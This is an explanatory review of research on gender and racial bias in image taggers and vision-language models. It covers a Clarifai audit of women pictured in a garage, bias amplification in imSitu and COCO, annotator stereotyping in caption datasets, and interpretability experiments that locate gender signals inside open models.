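A provider's vocabulary can also mislead an auditor. Barlas and colleagues found that IBM Watson had three similarly worded tags for people, used them differently, and never gave all three to the same portrait. An auditor who searched for only one of these tags could easily conclude that Watson had failed to recognize someone.

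### Women in a garage

Clarifai recognized about 97% of the women as women in the composite images of the wedding dress shop, but only about 6% of the same women in the images of the mechanic's garage. In the garage images, it tagged 116 of them as men and gave 174 no clear gender.

A shortage of women in Clarifai's training images of garages could explain the gap, but a general shortage of women could not, since it would have hurt recognition in the dress shop too. Suppose a woman's face favors "woman" by three to one, and the training photographs of garages show nine men for every woman. A model that multiplies the two ratios gets odds of 3 × 1/9, or one to three, for "woman" and tags her "man". If the photographs of dress shops show nine women for every man, the same face gets odds of 27 to one for "woman" in a dress shop. A man whose face favors "man" by three to one would be more likely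 to be tagged "woman" than "man" in the dress shop, which could account for the 72 men Clarifai tagged as women.

Annotators could have produced the same odds by guessing people's gender. Suppose four of every ten people in the garage photographs were women, but annotators mistook three of those four for men because the women wore overalls or had their backs to the camera. The labels would then record nine men for every woman, and the model would learn the same thing it learns from photographs with too few women.

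Clarifai's vocabulary may explain part of the dress shop result if "bride" was counted as a feminine word. It would not explain why 116 women pictured in the garage were labeled with masculine words.

Clarifai's limit of 20 tags could explain many of the 174 women whose tags gave no clear gender. If "woman" ranked 12th for a plain portrait and the garage added ten higher-scoring tags, "woman" would fall to 22nd and be cut, even if its own score stayed the same. But only two men in the garage had tags that gave no clear gender, so "man" presumably scored higher there than "woman" did, which again suggests an association between garages and men.

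A policy against gendered words is the least likely explanation, because Clarifai tagged 288 of the 290 men as men in the same garage.

The remaining possible causes are the training photographs, the annotators, and some quirk of the one garage in the study. An auditor could test for a quirk by using 20 different garages, and could test for a tag limit by requesting more tags, if the service allows it. But test images can't show whether Clarifai's training set had few photographs of women in garages or many in which annotators had labeled the women as men.

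### Bias amplification

Public image collections show how strong such associations can be. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, examined two of them. In imSitu, each picture has labels for an activity and for who is doing it. The other was COCO, the collection of everyday photographs behind many of the captioning studies. For each activity or object o and gender g, they calculated

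bias score = pictures with o and g / pictures with o and either gender

In imSitu, 47% of the 212 activities leaned at least 70–30 toward one gender. In COCO, 87% of the 66 objects appeared more often with men than with women. But about 69% of the COCO pictures with a gender label show men, so even an object with no connection to gender would appear more often with men.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a model on each collection and calculated the same scores from its predictions for new pictures. Women were the cooks in 67% of the training pictures of cooking and 84% of the pictures that the model labeled as cooking. The researchers call this increase bias amplification. On average, the labels' original leanings grew by 5.0 percentage points in imSitu and 3.6 in COCO. Labels that already leaned at least 70–30 had larger increases, of 7.2 points in imSitu and 8.1 in COCO. But only 46% of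 the activities in imSitu showed any amplification.

Training a model to be accurate can make it amplify bias. If 67% of cooks are women and the picture gives no other clue, a model that always answers "woman" is right 67% of the time, while one that answers "woman" at random 67% of the time is right only 0.67² + 0.33², or about 56% of the time. Exaggerating the bias improves accuracy most when the model can't identify much about the person from the image. The imSitu model got both the activity and a role in it right only about 24% of the time, so a better model might amplify bias less.

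The researchers reduced the amplification without retraining either model. They adjusted the predictions for a whole batch of pictures, aiming to bring the gender ratio for each activity or object within five percentage points of the ratio in the training data. This cut amplification by 40.5% in imSitu and 47.5% in COCO, while accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points, so many of the exaggerated predictions had probably scored only slightly higher than the alternatives. However, matching the ratio in the training data does not ensure equal treatment. The method also needs many pictures at once, while a tagging service often has to answer one request at a time.

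Outsiders can't measure amplification in a commercial service because they can't see its training data. If women make up 84% of the people a service tags as cooking, the model may have exaggerated a 67% share in that data or reproduced an 84% share.

### Gender in the background and the colors

Associations with gender go well beyond activities and objects. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* reports how well classifiers could predict the gender label of a photograph after the researchers removed most of its content. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a classifier would rank a random picture of a woman as more feminine than a random picture of a man. Random guessing would score 50.

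| What the classifier could use | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93 | 81 |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 75 | 63 |
| The picture with a rectangle over the person | 71 | 63 |
| The average amounts of red, green and blue | 58 | 59 |

The colors probably help because many of the men in these collections are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up. A score of 58 is too low to be much use for a single picture, but a model can combine many weak clues. A tagging service could respond to the colors of a garage without recognizing the garage.

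The study shows that these clues exist, but not that any tagging service uses them. When the researchers blacked out everything except the person, the COCO classifier scored 92.7, almost as high as with the whole picture. The background therefore adds little when the person is clearly visible. This makes it more surprising that a garage had such a large effect on Clarifai's tags for people facing the camera in good light.

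### How annotators describe people

Models also learn from the words people choose. The makers of an early caption collection assumed that workers who knew nothing about a photograph would describe only what it showed. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (Van Miltenburg, 2016) examined a larger collection that includes the early one and has five descriptions for each of more than 30,000 pictures. It found that workers often went beyond what the pictures showed. In one picture, a woman and a man with his arms crossed are looking at each other. Two of the five workers called the man "her boss", and only one worker described only what was visible.

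He sorted these unwarranted inferences into six kinds: what people are doing, their ethnicity, the event, their goal, how they are related, and their status or occupation. He gives examples of each but doesn't count them, so the paper can't show how common they are or whether workers made them more often about women.

Van Miltenburg looked for pictures in which at least one worker had put a racial term before the word "baby". He reports that this happened for 5 of 504 white babies (1%), 3 of 66 Asian babies (5%) and 4 of 36 Black babies (11%), and concludes that workers treat white as the default. The numbers are very small, and workers usually left out race for Black and Asian babies too. Still, the chat models in two earlier audits named the race of Black people but rarely or never called anyone white, and captions like these are one possible source of that pattern.

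Van Miltenburg suggested that training on several languages might make models rely less on what stands out to people in one country. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) gives some reason to doubt this, because Dutch and German workers also made unwarranted inferences, particularly that a woman with an infant was its mother. For one picture, workers in Dutch, German and English all suggested that the woman was a grandmother. More descriptions per picture would help with rarer guesses, such as that of the German worker who described two flight attendants in pantsuits as lesbians.

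The Chicago portraits have no setting that could prompt such guesses, but workers still described the groups differently. The table, from Otterbacher and colleagues, shows the percentage of descriptions that mentioned race, ethnicity, nationality or religion, and the percentage that included an opinion of the person.

| Person in the portrait | Race: India | Race: US | Opinion: India | Opinion: US |
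|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 62 | 62 | 32 | 23 |
| Asian men | 51 | 58 | 21 | 21 |
| Black women | 35 | 40 | 28 | 25 |
| Black men | 44 | 42 | 18 | 16 |
| Latina women | 29 | 39 | 35 | 25 |
| Latino men | 31 | 31 | 30 | 20 |
| White women | 30 | 28 | 30 | 27 |
| White men | 29 | 39 | 23 | 21 |

Otterbacher and colleagues also conclude that white is the default, but the main difference in their results is between Asian people and the other groups. American workers mentioned race about as often for white men as for Black and Latina women.

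The opinion columns partly match the 2018 audit, in which Clarifai's descriptions focused on looks more for women than for men and less for Black people than for others. Workers gave opinions least often about Black men, but showed no similar pattern for Black women. The gender gap in the workers' opinions was also fairly small, whereas gender accounted for 44% of the variation in how much Clarifai's descriptions focused on looks. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that if Clarifai learned from workers like these, something else widened the gender gap.

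The choice of annotators may matter as well. White American men used abstract words, such as opinions and traits, for 82% of the portraits of white women they described, compared with 61% for white American women, though the difference is only borderline significant. Task design can also have an effect. In *Social Cues, Social Biases* (2018), Otterbacher found that workers' language became more biased when they could see a picture's "popular tags". If later workers copy earlier ones in this way, collecting more labels per picture won't necessarily average the bias out.

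Much of the newer training data comes from captions already on the web. In *Uncurated Image Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) added demographic labels to part of one such collection, Google Conceptual Captions, because few tools existed for studying bias in collections that large. They warn that bias may be getting worse as developers collect data with less control over its contents.

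### Looking inside open models

Training data shows only what a model could have learned. To find out what it did learn, researchers can examine the numbers it computes between receiving a picture and writing an answer, then change them to see whether the answer changes.

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* tests models on generated pictures of workers whose faces are hidden. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. At each layer, the researchers compared the strongest patches with the model's representations of masculine words, such as "father", and feminine words, such as "mother". This gave a score from −1 (entirely masculine) to +1 (entirely feminine).

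For firefighters and construction workers, the score was masculine in every layer, and the models output "male" when prompted to guess gender. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the score leaned feminine in the middle layers and then dropped sharply, and most outputs were again "male". The paper describes this drop as suppression of the feminine signal.

To test whether the signal affects the answer, the researchers removed it from one middle layer of a model called Qwen2-VL. They calculated a direction d, of length 1, that runs from the average masculine word to the average feminine one. They then subtracted the part of each patch's list h that lies along it:

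new h = h − (h · d) d

For example, if h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), then h · d is 3 and the new list is (0, 4), with everything unrelated to d unchanged. The share of nurses the model called female fell from 65% to 30%, and the share of preschool teachers fell from 60% to 40%. There were only 20 pictures per occupation, so the change for nurses is about seven pictures.

In a second test, they added a feminine direction for three occupations that the model usually labeled male. The share of "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100%, while adding a random direction of the same size made almost no difference. Together, the tests are good evidence that the signal influences the answer. They don't show what weakens the signal in the later layers, which the researchers call an open question.

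The study also compared possible sources of the pattern:

- **Later training:** A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, showed the same drop in a milder form. The drop therefore seems to begin in the original training and grow afterward.
- **Language:** When the model received only the name of an occupation such as "nurse", the feminine signal grew toward the end instead of shrinking. The paper concludes that the associations originate in the part of the model that processes images. But the drop happens in later layers, so those layers may simply handle pictures and words differently.
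- **Color:** Changing a construction worker's hat to pink roughly halved the masculine signal, and pink scrubs more than doubled a nurse's feminine signal compared with blue ones.

The pictures are a possible weakness because, as the paper mentions, image generators tend to draw a man when asked for "a human". If the hidden-face florists had slightly masculine builds, "male" would be a reasonable guess and not just a default. A person removed pictures with visible signs of gender but may have missed subtle signs. The researchers also tested real photographs, though only of construction workers and medical staff.

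The main lesson for outside tests is that neutral captions can hide a gender association. Most of the models' plain descriptions left out gender, so an auditor who read only those would find nothing wrong, even though one direct question could reveal the association. It could also affect other products built on the same model. In a preliminary test, the researchers searched for pictures whose internal representations were most similar to those of the florists and preschool teachers, and 70–80% of the matches showed women. An image search could therefore return mostly women where the same model's answers lean male. However, the women in that small test set were mostly indoors and the men outdoors, so the search may have matched the settings rather than gender.

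In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the 2017 study) looked for the layers that most affect a model's answers. They asked open models two questions about the same photograph, such as whether it showed a male nurse and whether it showed a female nurse. While a model processed the question with the wrong gender, they blended in the numbers that one layer had computed for the question with the right gender, then measured how much the answer changed. Late language layers usually had the largest effect.

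This is weak evidence of where bias comes from. If the photograph shows a male nurse, an unbiased model should answer the two questions differently, so the test partly locates correct recognition of gender. Some results are also odd. In LLaVA-1.5, changing the layers that process the image had a clear effect, even though those layers normally receive only the picture, which was the same for both questions, so there should have been nothing to change.

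The researchers then weakened six layers of one model to see whether weakening the layers with the largest effects reduced bias the most. The correlation between a layer's effect and the reduction in bias was only 0.33, and weakening the layer with the second-largest effect made almost no difference. With six layers, even a much higher correlation could be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that their method shows where replacing numbers changes the output, not how the bias arises.

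### How far this carries over to commercial services

These findings identify possible causes in a commercial service, but they don't establish which one is responsible. The evidence about photographs probably applies best to commercial services. Classifiers trained on COCO with the person covered still did better than chance on OpenImages, so at least some of the same associations appear in both datasets. A commercial model trained on ordinary photographs has probably learned some of them too, unless the company took steps to avoid them.

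The evidence about model internals is harder to apply, because the experiments that changed internal numbers used fairly small open models, and the taggers of 2018 were a different kind of system. Even among open models, results on simpler tests vary a great deal. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) compared six models by subtracting the error rate for women from the error rate for men. Phi-3.5-Vision had almost no gap in captions for COCO photographs (−0.1 points), but on two tests of choosing "his" or "her" it made more errors for men, by 13 and 36 points. MiniCPM made more errors for women on the same two tests, by 28 and 45 points.

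Xiang and colleagues also report that three of the six models favored different genders on two sets of captions. This is much weaker evidence, because the smaller set had only 119 pictures of each gender and the gaps there were 0.84 points, or one picture.

Their main experiment suggests that examples in the prompt can cause inconsistent descriptions, which outsiders could easily overlook. They put a few example pictures with captions or sentences in the prompt before asking about a new picture. With eight examples that showed only women, MiniCPM's error rate on one of the pronoun tests went from 27.5 points higher for women to 27.2 points higher for men, although its weights and training data stayed the same. A commercial service could add instructions or examples to every request without telling customers, who could then mistake a change in them for a new model.

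Researchers can learn least from open models about two sources of inconsistent descriptions, thresholds and vocabularies, because each company chooses its own. A company could easily check these by looking up the score for "woman" on every garage picture, including those where the tag didn't appear, and searching its training labels for women in garages.

Outside auditors could use open models to check whether their tests can tell different causes of inconsistent descriptions apart. They could train one tagger on photographs with few women in garages, another on photographs in which annotators had mistaken women for men, and a third on balanced data but with a strict limit on tags. They would then send all three the same composite images. If two of the taggers returned much the same tags, the audit couldn't tell those two causes apart in a commercial service either.
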